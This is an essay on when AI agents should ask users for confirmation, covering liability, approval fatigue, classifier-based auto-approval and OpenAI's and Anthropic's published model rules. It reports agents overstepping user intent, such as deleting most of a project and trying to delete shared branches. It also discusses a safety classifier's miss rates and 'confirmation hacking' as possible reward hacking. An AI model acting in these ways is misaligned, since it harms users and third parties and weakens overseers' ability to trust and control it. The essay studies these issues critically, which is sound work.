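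Suppose an agent fills in a 60-field insurance application for a user and gets one field wrong, the date of an old knee operation. The agent asks, "Submit application?" The user says yes, and two years later the insurer refuses a claim because the date was wrong. The record shows that the user approved the application, but not that the agent chose the date or that the prompt didn't display it.

Confirmation prompts can serve people other than users, as some legal advice to developers shows. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise companies whose agents use other companies' websites. They suggest that an agent pause to let the user review a website's terms, or at least log the terms it accepts and show them to the user later. Otherwise the terms may not bind the user, and the website's owner may block the agent or hold its developer liable. The user may benefit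 from seeing the terms, but the main reason they give is the developer's risk.

Defenders of accountability can reply that it also protects users. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and records can show that a user did not approve something. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that under European law an agent's click generally binds the user only if the agent acted within the authority the user gave it. If the user allowed a purchase of up to €100 and the agent spent €400, the user generally doesn't owe the merchant the money, and may have a claim against the company that provided the agent. An exception applies when the merchant had good reason to think the agent had authority. Rida describes a planned European digital identity wallet that could carry proof of the €100 limit, which merchants could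 check before selling.

This reply is right about some records. The insurance customer would be much better off with a log showing that the agent had chosen the wrong date and that the prompt had left the date out. A log that records only "approved, 14:02" helps the deployer. To help users too, it should include their original request and exactly what the prompt showed them, and they should be able to get a copy.

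How much responsibility an approval should carry also depends on who gives it. Shavit and colleagues compare a diagnostic agent that a doctor uses in a hospital with one that a company sells to the public. The doctor can judge whether a diagnosis is plausible, so her approval is better evidence of an informed decision than a patient's, and more of the responsibility may belong to her. When a patient uses the agent at home, more of it may belong to the company, because patients usually can't make that judgement.

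### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike the third parties in the examples so far, Amazon found out about the agent in time to object. It sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the website. Amazon complained that the assistant logged in to customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, and that Perplexity ignored requests to stop.

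Confirmation prompts could not have settled this dispute, because the objection came from Amazon. The customer had asked for the batteries and would have approved the purchase.

Some of the interests Amazon has presented are ones its customers share, such as keeping their accounts secure and private. Others serve Amazon more than its customers. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon argued it has to filter out visits by AI agents before it charges advertisers. Perplexity accused Amazon of suing because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Most shoppers would probably be glad to have an agent view the advertisements instead of them.

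In March 2026, a federal district court in California temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The judge's reason was that Amazon itself hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. The ruling followed a 2016 decision in favour of Facebook, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website's owner can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with it.

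The Ninth Circuit reversed the ban on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using agents. It limited its decision to what "access" meant under this law and on these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways.

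The decision is good for users who want to choose their own agent, but it may leave them more exposed. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts McCarthy's article, asks what follows for users if they are the ones accessing the website. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its customer terms. Under the court's reasoning, a shopper, rather than Perplexity, could be the one who broke those terms, even if she has never read them.

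Goldman sees no easy answer. If every website owner's wishes were legally binding, people could get into legal trouble for not checking whether each site allowed their software. But owners do need to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had made its wishes very clear.

The Ninth Circuit refused in September to reconsider its decision, but the case continues. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December a judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet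 made a final decision on who is responsible for what the assistant does.

If an agent identified itself, Amazon could protect its own interests without going through the user, by admitting the agent, limiting it or turning it away. But a retailer could block an agent for a good reason, such as poor security, or a bad one, such as the agent being too good at finding lower prices elsewhere.

### Whether the agent is loyal to its user

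Users also need protection from the companies behind their own agents. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes a hypothetical travel agent that books an expensive hotel because the hotel is affiliated with the company running the agent, and never mentions cheaper hotels with better reviews. Even if the agent asked for confirmation and the user read every word, the prompt would show only the hotel the agent had picked.

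Genasci Smith and colleagues give the real example of Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. It is convenient for shoppers, but it also keeps them in the app, gives Amazon data about purchases from its competitors, and could steer people towards Amazon's advertisers. The researchers object that users have no way of knowing how the agent weighs Amazon's interests against users' interests, though they don't claim to have caught it steering anyone.

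They propose that developers and deployers should owe users a duty of loyalty, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, at least in areas such as finance and health care. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would have four parts:

1. Companies disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
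2. They don't let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests.
3. They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. They get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want to limit confirmation prompts to cases where mistakes would be especially serious and hard to reverse. They think disclosure alone is too weak because people need time, attention and a decent alternative to make use of it. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough. A user who pays $30 too much for a hotel will probably never find out, and wouldn't sue over that amount anyway.

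A recent lawsuit concerns the third duty. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action from November 2026, which claims that after users switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, the users had already refused to share this data, and another prompt wouldn't have helped.

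Imposing the duty would take new law or regulation. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft when the Stanford brief came out in August 2026.

Loyalty to the user doesn't help Priya. A perfectly loyal agent might still send Daniel's email, and might be more willing to solve a CAPTCHA than a disloyal one. Lawyers have duties to the court as well as to their clients, and can't lie to a judge even if a client wants them to. An agent's duty to its user would need similar limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues partly address this by proposing credentials that would show a bank or shop who the user is, which company controls the agent, and what the user has authorised. Today an agent often logs in with the user's details, so the bank can't tell when the agent has gone beyond its instructions.

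### Do these interests usually coincide?

One could object that this overemphasizes unusual cases. Most of the time, everyone wants the agent to avoid the same mistakes. If it is about to pay the wrong person, the user wants to keep the money, the intended recipient wants to be paid, and the deployer wants to avoid a complaint. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, everyone but the attacker wants it to stop. Even Daniel has reasons to protect Priya, since she may never trust him again if he doesn't.

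| What the agent is about to do | The user | Other people affected | The deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the wrong account | Wants it to stop | The rightful payee wants it to stop | Wants it to stop |
| Send passwords to an attacker | Wants it to stop | The user's contacts want it to stop | Wants it to stop |
| Reveal a colleague's illness in an accurate email | May want it to go ahead | The colleague wants it to stop | Has little at stake |
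| Solve a CAPTCHA to buy scarce tickets | Wants it to go ahead | The website and other fans want it to stop | Wants a useful product, but fears a lawsuit |
| Book a worse hotel that pays a commission | Would want it to stop, if they knew | The hotel wants it to go ahead | Gains if it goes ahead |

The objection is probably right about ordinary errors. The user wouldn't have wanted any of the five more serious mistakes in OpenAI's test of Operator, which included the misdirected email and the wrong dish. A prompt to the user is a sensible safeguard against them all, and it protects other people as a side effect.

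A test for mistakes in carrying out the user's task will mostly find cases where the user's interests and other people's coincide. Daniel's agent would probably pass, because it announced the delay, gave the right date and asked before sending. To find out how often agents help their users in ways that harm other people, a developer would have to include those people in the test, for instance by asking people in Priya's position whether they would have wanted the email sent.

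## How often to ask, and who pays for asking

A confirmation prompt can protect someone only if the user reads it. Daniel might have noticed Priya's diagnosis if the launch email had been the only thing his agent asked about that morning, but he would probably have pressed send if it had been the sixtieth. People who have approved many prompts tend to approve the next one without reading it, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Adding a prompt to a checklist can therefore make the user less likely to read the others, so someone has to decide which risks are worth the user's attention.

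### Adding the catch rate

The earlier rule for when to ask took for granted that a prompt always catches the error. Let q be the catch rate, meaning the share of errors that users notice and stop when the agent asks. The agent should then ask when

q × p × L > c

The meeting email has a 1 per cent chance of error, an error would cost $105 in total, and each prompt takes 20 cents' worth of attention. If users catch every error, the prompt saves $1.05 on average. If they catch one in ten, it saves about 11 cents, which is less than the attention is worth. The prompt breaks even when users catch about 19 per cent of errors.

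Someone who clicks "yes" without reading also gives the prompt less attention, perhaps 2 cents' worth. A prompt that catches one error in ten seems worth having at that price, but this comparison leaves out the prompt's effect on other prompts.

Suppose an agent asks ten questions a day, each guarding against an expected loss of $2, and the user catches half the errors. The questions save $10 a day. The developer then adds forty questions, each guarding against an expected loss of 10 cents, and the user's catch rate falls to 20 per cent. The fifty questions cover $24 of expected losses a day but save only $4.80. These figures are invented, but they show how a team can make users less safe by adding questions one at a time, even if each is sensible on its own.

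### How many errors users catch

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 per cent. Neither figure measures the share of harmful commands that users catch. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a user who reads every prompt carefully should approve all 97.

To measure the catch rate, someone has to plant errors and count how many people stop. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after fifty or more prompts.

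The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could also reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for replacing the prompts. Hossain and colleagues found much higher catch rates, of 45 to 76 per cent, probably in part because half the requests in their study were unsafe.

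Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

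The survey also suggests that people ration their attention. About 77 per cent of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. But the respondents were volunteers, many recruited online or through professional contacts, and they were reporting their own behaviour. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have prompted this extra care.

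In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 158, the harm had already happened, while the others described attacks or weaknesses that could cause it. The researchers worked out their categories by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

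They concluded that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. A few reports belonged to both groups. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so the user can't tell what it will do by reading the prompt more carefully.

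People post reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often a prompt prevented harm. One report shows how annoyance can lead to damage. A user switched off an agent's delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

### Who does the checking

Hossain and colleagues' most effective prompt took people a median of 33 seconds. A user who spent that long on each of a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes a day checking the agent's work. The developer bears almost none of this burden. It could reduce the same risk by testing the model more, building a better undo function or running a second model as a check, but each of those costs it money. A prompt mostly takes up users' time, and may give the developer a record of their approval. The developer does lose money if tired users leave for a competitor.

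Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice can be rational, although security experts often describe people who ignore warnings as lazy. He imagined an attack that hits 1 per cent of users each year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. That averages just under one second per user per day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow each day uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

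Herley also argued that people will put only limited effort into security. Once they reach that limit, they can follow a new piece of advice only by dropping an old one. And the losses they avoid may not be theirs. American customers were being asked to use their own time to protect their banks' money, because banks were already refunding most victims of online fraud, and a federal regulation limited a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days.

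His argument applies to many agent prompts. A user who counts only their own losses has no reason to check the date in the meeting email, because most of the loss would fall on the recipient. Unlike a bank, the recipient has no fraud department, and they may never learn that there was a prompt. Ignoring the prompt is rational in Herley's sense, but that doesn't make it fair. A prompt meant to protect outsiders relies on the attention of a user who gains little from checking.

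The argument is weaker where one mistake can be ruinous. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40 per cent involved a permanent loss. To repeat Herley's calculation for agents, one would need to know how often ordinary users suffer such losses, which can't be worked out from a collection of complaints.

If users' attention is limited, a developer can't use prompts to guard against every loss. Suppose the developer decides that users will properly read two prompts a day, and the agent has four tasks. The user would catch the same share of errors in each task if asked about it.

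| Step | Expected loss to the user | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Order a printer | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Renew a subscription | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Email the meeting details | $0.05 | $1.05 |
| Send a charity's volunteers their rota | $0.04 | $1.64 |

A developer that counts only the user's losses will have the agent ask about the printer and the subscription, while one that counts everyone's losses will have it ask about the rota and the printer. In both cases the agent sends the email without asking, although a prompt would be well worth the 20 cents it costs if users read it. Research on fatigue can help a developer decide to allow two prompts, but not whose losses to count when choosing them.

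### Approving the plan or reviewing the result

Developers have tried several ways to make agents ask for approval less often, and each depends on an assumption about where the danger lies or what an approval means.

In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user approves a whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic says the overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgement. It reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they engage with plans. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, such as a preference for a different design, so the figures don't measure how many more dangers people catch when reviewing plans.

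Plan approval works if the danger is visible at the start. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that said "delete old branches" would have looked fine without showing which copies Claude would delete.

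Grouped review leaves the user's decision until the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. It also shows the agent what each command did, so the agent can undo its mistakes. Agents corrected themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the changes from the other 3 were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

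This approach assumes that nothing irreversible happens before the review. Changes to files can often be undone, but reading a password can't, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Messages are harder to hold for review. An agent could keep the day's emails in an outbox until evening, but someone waiting for meeting details may need them at noon.

A late review can also waste work, because an early mistake may spoil the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end. A user who has to review two hundred changes at six o'clock may approve them as carelessly as they would two hundred separate prompts.

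### Does repeated approval show a preference?

Another remedy is for the agent to learn from what the user has approved before. If someone has allowed forty calendar changes in a row, the agent could reasonably stop asking about them. Salerno and colleagues describe two research systems of this kind. One, Hedwig, uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should seek further input. The other predicts whether a person will choose to share data, based on the context and their past decisions.

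These systems need approvals to reflect what the user wants. The forty approvals might show that the user is happy for the agent to manage the calendar, or that they stopped reading the requests after the fifth. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since their interviewees also approved requests out of habit or to meet a deadline. One often approved without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. A system that learned from those approvals would treat hurried decisions as lasting preferences.

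People can also want an agent to ask before acting and still approve actions they should refuse. In a study by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask". Yet their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

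A developer could look for signs of tiredness before learning from an approval. A "yes" after twenty seconds at the start of a session is better evidence than a "yes" after one second at the end. The developer could also show users a few of their approvals the next morning and ask whether they still agree. That would take some extra attention, but much less than a prompt for every action.

Even forty thoughtful approvals of emails about his colleagues would tell Daniel's agent nothing about what Priya would accept.

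"Always allow" buttons have a related weakness. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that each click widens what the agent may do, and that no product they examined had a principled way to narrow it again.

### Letting a classifier decide

The most radical remedy is to have another model approve most actions. Anthropic's auto mode does this with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. When Anthropic tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent), including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so adding the human check would have raised the total only to 943.

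The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that the classifier still let through 11 per cent. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

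The earlier results also show that Anthropic had to choose between two kinds of error. A fast first check missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A slower second check of whatever the first had flagged cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic used both checks, accepting more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. Douglas described the same trade-off in toxicology, and the test results alone couldn't determine which balance was right.

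In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Automating approval therefore still requires working out what a user's earlier approval covers.

Wang and colleagues argue that technical design can't remove the need for people in these decisions, because a model can't supply facts that the user never mentioned, and an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. They also cite industry practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 prompted users to approve actions as they arose, and none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions. That last finding is now much weaker support for their argument, because Anthropic's classifier, which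 does something very similar, became the default in August. Their point about missing facts still holds, since no classifier could have inferred that the stranded traveller's father was in hospital.

A classifier saves the user's attention but needs extra computation, for which Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. It can also protect people whom the user might overlook. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. Claude picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A tired user might have approved the cancellation, but the classifier's rules block changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't start. This means the company decides which outsiders deserve protection, using a list that most users will never read.

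### Questions the agent did not need to ask

OpenAI treats some requests for confirmation as a fault. In its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4, it listed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among its tests for deceptive behaviour and said earlier research had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's account of the test doesn't explain why it calls a needless question deceptive, but related research may suggest a reason. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists "confirmation hacking", apparently the same behaviour, next to "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls calculator hacking a form of reward hacking, which means that a model finds a way to score well in training without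 doing what the score was meant to encourage. By analogy, a model might learn that asking "Shall I go ahead?" earns credit for caution or postpones difficult work. The question would then mislead the user, who would reasonably assume that the model needed an answer. This explanation is an inference from the terms' similar names and their being listed together, since Sheahan and Carroll don't define "confirmation hacking".

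Williams and colleagues explain how OpenAI measures such behaviours. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model judges whether that reply shows the fault. The conversations come from ordinary chat, not from agents making purchases, and Sheahan and Carroll don't count confirmation hacking among the faults most relevant to agents. So the test doesn't mean that OpenAI regards its own compulsory prompts as deceptive.

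Anthropic has put more emphasis on the opposite error, asking too little. It trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. That suggests Claude asks more when it has more reason to be unsure, though it doesn't show that Claude asks the right questions. Anthropic also recognises that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness.

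The two policies are compatible, because an agent can ask when a request is unclear and carry on when it isn't. But trying hard to reduce needless questions risks making the agent skip necessary ones, and vice versa. OpenAI found that in health conversations GPT-5.4 asked for much less background than GPT-5.2 had. GPT-5.4 answered more precisely when it already had enough information, but was worse at asking when something might be missing. A developer has to report both needless and missed questions to show this trade-off.

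The kind of question may matter as much as the number. A user can say yes to "Send this email?" automatically, but has to pick a name to answer "Do you mean Maria Lopez or Maria Chen?" Fatigue may therefore affect users' answers less when the agent asks for a missing fact than when it asks for approval, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of question.

Someone also has to decide which questions are unnecessary. If Daniel's agent had asked, "Should I mention why the launch is late?", a judge who looked only at his instruction might have marked the question as unnecessary, even though Priya would have found it very useful.

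## What it means to state a choice, and reasons not to

OpenAI requires a prompt before every message an agent sends, but readers of its guide have to infer whom that prompt protects. A developer could state such a choice in three ways, which help different people.

The developer could announce the rule. A user who knows that the agent will ask before it sends anything can leave the desk without worrying about what goes out. The developer could also give its reason, for instance that agents sometimes pick the wrong recipient, and list the interests it weighed. If it disclosed that it had weighed the user's embarrassment against the user's time and left out everyone else's losses, the people it left out would have something to dispute. Or it could put the reason in the text that trains or instructs the model. The model might then apply the reason to a case the rule doesn't mention, such as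 a calendar invitation titled "Cover for Priya during chemo".

A developer can do any of these without the others. OpenAI's computer-use guide mostly announces rules. A company could also train a model on reasons that the public never sees. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* worried that a company might publish one set of principles while its internal models follow another that puts the company first.

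OpenAI publishes some reasons that it doesn't want its models to act on directly. Its Model Spec, first released in 2024, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec opens with the company's own goals, but that models should use this opening only to resolve ambiguities. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that aim on their own. It argues that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

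### The reasons in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025: an agent should stay within limits the user has agreed to, and it should control its side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares the agent to a consultant working under a contract that sets out the job.

OpenAI (2025) gave fuller reasons in the October version of the Spec. Asking about every step would be impractical, so an agent sometimes has to act alone. To avoid costly surprises, it should first agree with the user on which sub-goals it may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the agent proposes flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything. The agent may not go beyond the agreement, even when doing so seems to be in the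 user's interest. OpenAI also argued against making the limits too tight, because constant confirmations could train users to approve everything.

A reader can see that OpenAI was weighing saving the user time against the risk of surprising them. But the agreement is only between the user and the agent. A consultant and a client can't decide between themselves whether to publish a neighbour's medical records, so the comparison with a consultant doesn't help much with what an agent owes people outside the agreement.

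In the principle on side effects, OpenAI went further and told models to prefer whatever is least disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users", and easy to reverse where possible. It also told them to prefer actions the agent can undo itself to ones the user would have to undo. But it didn't specify how much weight non-users should get. If the quickest way to free up an afternoon for the user is to move six colleagues' meetings, the agent should take the colleagues into account, but the principle doesn't settle whether the disruption to them is enough reason to leave the meetings where they are.

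OpenAI says an agent may advise a user who has fallen out with a peer but must never contact the peer on its own initiative, because doing so would overstep the user's instructions. The peer might also hate to receive such a message from a machine, but OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason.

OpenAI says it wants to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it makes as many rules as it can into weak defaults that context alone can override. It also gives deployers wide latitude, because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. Because OpenAI wrote this reason down, readers can check where it holds. It seems reasonable for shopping apps, weaker for an employee whose employer chose the software, and irrelevant to Priya, who isn't a customer of anyone involved.

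On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI believed the old text already contained these values and reorganised it to explain why models should behave as they do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as including attention to the circumstances of "those affected", which covers Priya as well as Daniel.

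In the same revision, OpenAI also moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which no user or deployer can override, to the "user" level, where an explicit instruction can override it. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and regretted the move, but also reported an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice because users could already authorise such effects.

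The move makes sense for effects on the user, since someone who wants ten years of old email permanently deleted should be able to have that done. It is harder to defend for effects on other people. If the clause about non-users moved with the rest, Daniel may now be able to waive a protection meant for Priya. Rules that remain at the root level might still help her, since thezvi reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis there on the exposure of private personal information. But someone would still have to decide whether a manager's accurate email to his own team counts as exposure.

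The new examples have a similar gap. In one, a user is about to send an angry email, but the passage that thezvi quotes doesn't discuss the person who would receive it. The model may point out that the user could regret sending the email, but mustn't treat that guess as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's reason, in the same passage, is that a model which privately decides what people "really" want undermines their agency. This position is clear enough that a reader who wants more protection from their own temper knows what to object to.

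In another example, an agent ordering pad thai finds an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the agent to ask the user before telling the restaurant, rather than ignore the allergy or disclose it silently. Daniel's agent also found a health problem in an inbox, but it was someone else's. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do when values conflict. They could learn more from an example in which the user wants to disclose a health problem and the person who has it doesn't.

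### The reasons in Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company wrote it mainly for Claude and uses it in training, so it is giving its reasons to the model as well as to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, says it writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons to Claude and rely on its judgement. It accepts that strict rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to talk a model out of, but worries that training a model to follow a rule even where it makes no sense could teach it unintended lessons. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person. Such a model might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The same concern could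 apply to confirmation prompts, since a model trained to ask "Shall I send it?" without being given a reason might learn that the point of asking is to make the user responsible.

Anthropic acknowledges that pausing a long task to wait for a person can take a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways around the delay, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Claude should take particular care before anything potentially destructive, because mistakes can spread when nobody is watching, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan picks out a related instruction to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions.

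This is close to the earlier formula for when to ask, but without numbers. It also leaves "destructive" undefined. Wiping a database clearly counts, but it is unclear whether the word covers sending an email that reveals a diagnosis, which destroys nothing but cannot be undone.

Anthropic wants Claude to act on instructions from its "principals", meaning Anthropic itself, deployers and users, and to treat instructions from anyone else, including those in an email or a web page, as information. For Priya, this is better than a rule about who can give permission. Claude needn't obey "please keep this between us", but Anthropic has told it to take the sentence into account. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat outsiders with decency and care, and not to harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf.

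Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many values, including privacy, and says that it lists them in no particular order. So Anthropic has stated that outsiders' interests count, but leaves Claude to decide how much they count in each case. In effect, Claude chooses the weight w from the earlier calculation each time it drafts an email, and neither Daniel nor Priya can look up w beforehand.

Neither company's reasons show how its agents behave. OpenAI said in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Chan argues that developers should describe how they get models to follow such documents and report how far they succeed.

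### One entry, rewritten

For messages, OpenAI's list amounts to "ask before sending a message to a third party". A fuller entry would state whom the rule protects, what loss it prevents, the threshold for asking, who may change the rule, and why. These three versions are illustrations, not anyone's policy.

| | Keep the rule | Widen it | Narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | The user | The user, the recipients and anyone the message describes | The user |
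| What loss it prevents | A message in the user's name that the user would not have sent | The same, and the exposure of private information | A promise, purchase or legal duty that the user did not intend |
| When the agent asks | Before every message | Before every message, after taking out private details that the task doesn't need | Before a message that accepts, orders, cancels or promises something |
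| Who may change it | The user | The user, but only the person concerned can waive the privacy part | The user |
| Why | Other people will take the agent's words as the user's own | People who never see the prompt can't use it to protect themselves | Prompts for trivial messages use up attention that costly ones need |

Suppose an agent has three messages to send. One tells Maria that the user is running ten minutes late, one is Daniel's announcement about the launch, and one accepts a builder's quote for $2,400.

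If the author keeps the rule, the agent still asks about all three, so users won't notice any difference. But the entry is easier to criticise once its reason is stated. That reason doesn't cover messages that the user dictated, so the author can add an exception for them or admit that part of the reason was to keep the rule simple.

Under the wider rule, Daniel sees a draft that gives the new date and leaves out the diagnosis. If he asks the agent to put it back, the agent declines unless Priya has agreed, though he can still type it himself. The wider rule also protects recipients from one another. If the secretary of a support group for problem drinkers asked an agent to tell forty members about a change of room, the agent would hide their addresses. The message is accurate and the secretary would approve it, but visible addresses would show every member who the others are. The wider rule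 requires more judgement from the agent, which has to decide what is private and what the task needs, and will sometimes decide badly. It might, for example, remove a child's nut allergy from a note to a summer camp.

Under the narrower rule, the message to Maria goes out at once, which makes sense if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of a prompt. The builder's quote still needs confirmation, because even a 1 per cent chance of accepting the wrong quote and owing the full $2,400 is an expected loss of $24. Unless announcing a date counts as a promise, the launch email also goes out without a prompt, and Priya loses the small chance that Daniel would have spotted the problem.

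A developer could therefore be completely open about its choice and still leave outsiders worse off than they were under the unexplained rule. The reasons in the last column are all respectable, but someone still has to choose one.

### What critics can do with a reason

OpenAI makes a good case for openness about its own rules. It wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and it argues that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy. Knowing which would help Priya. If the agent was supposed to leave her illness out, she can report a fault, but if it was following a rule that counts only the user's losses, she has to argue against the rule instead.

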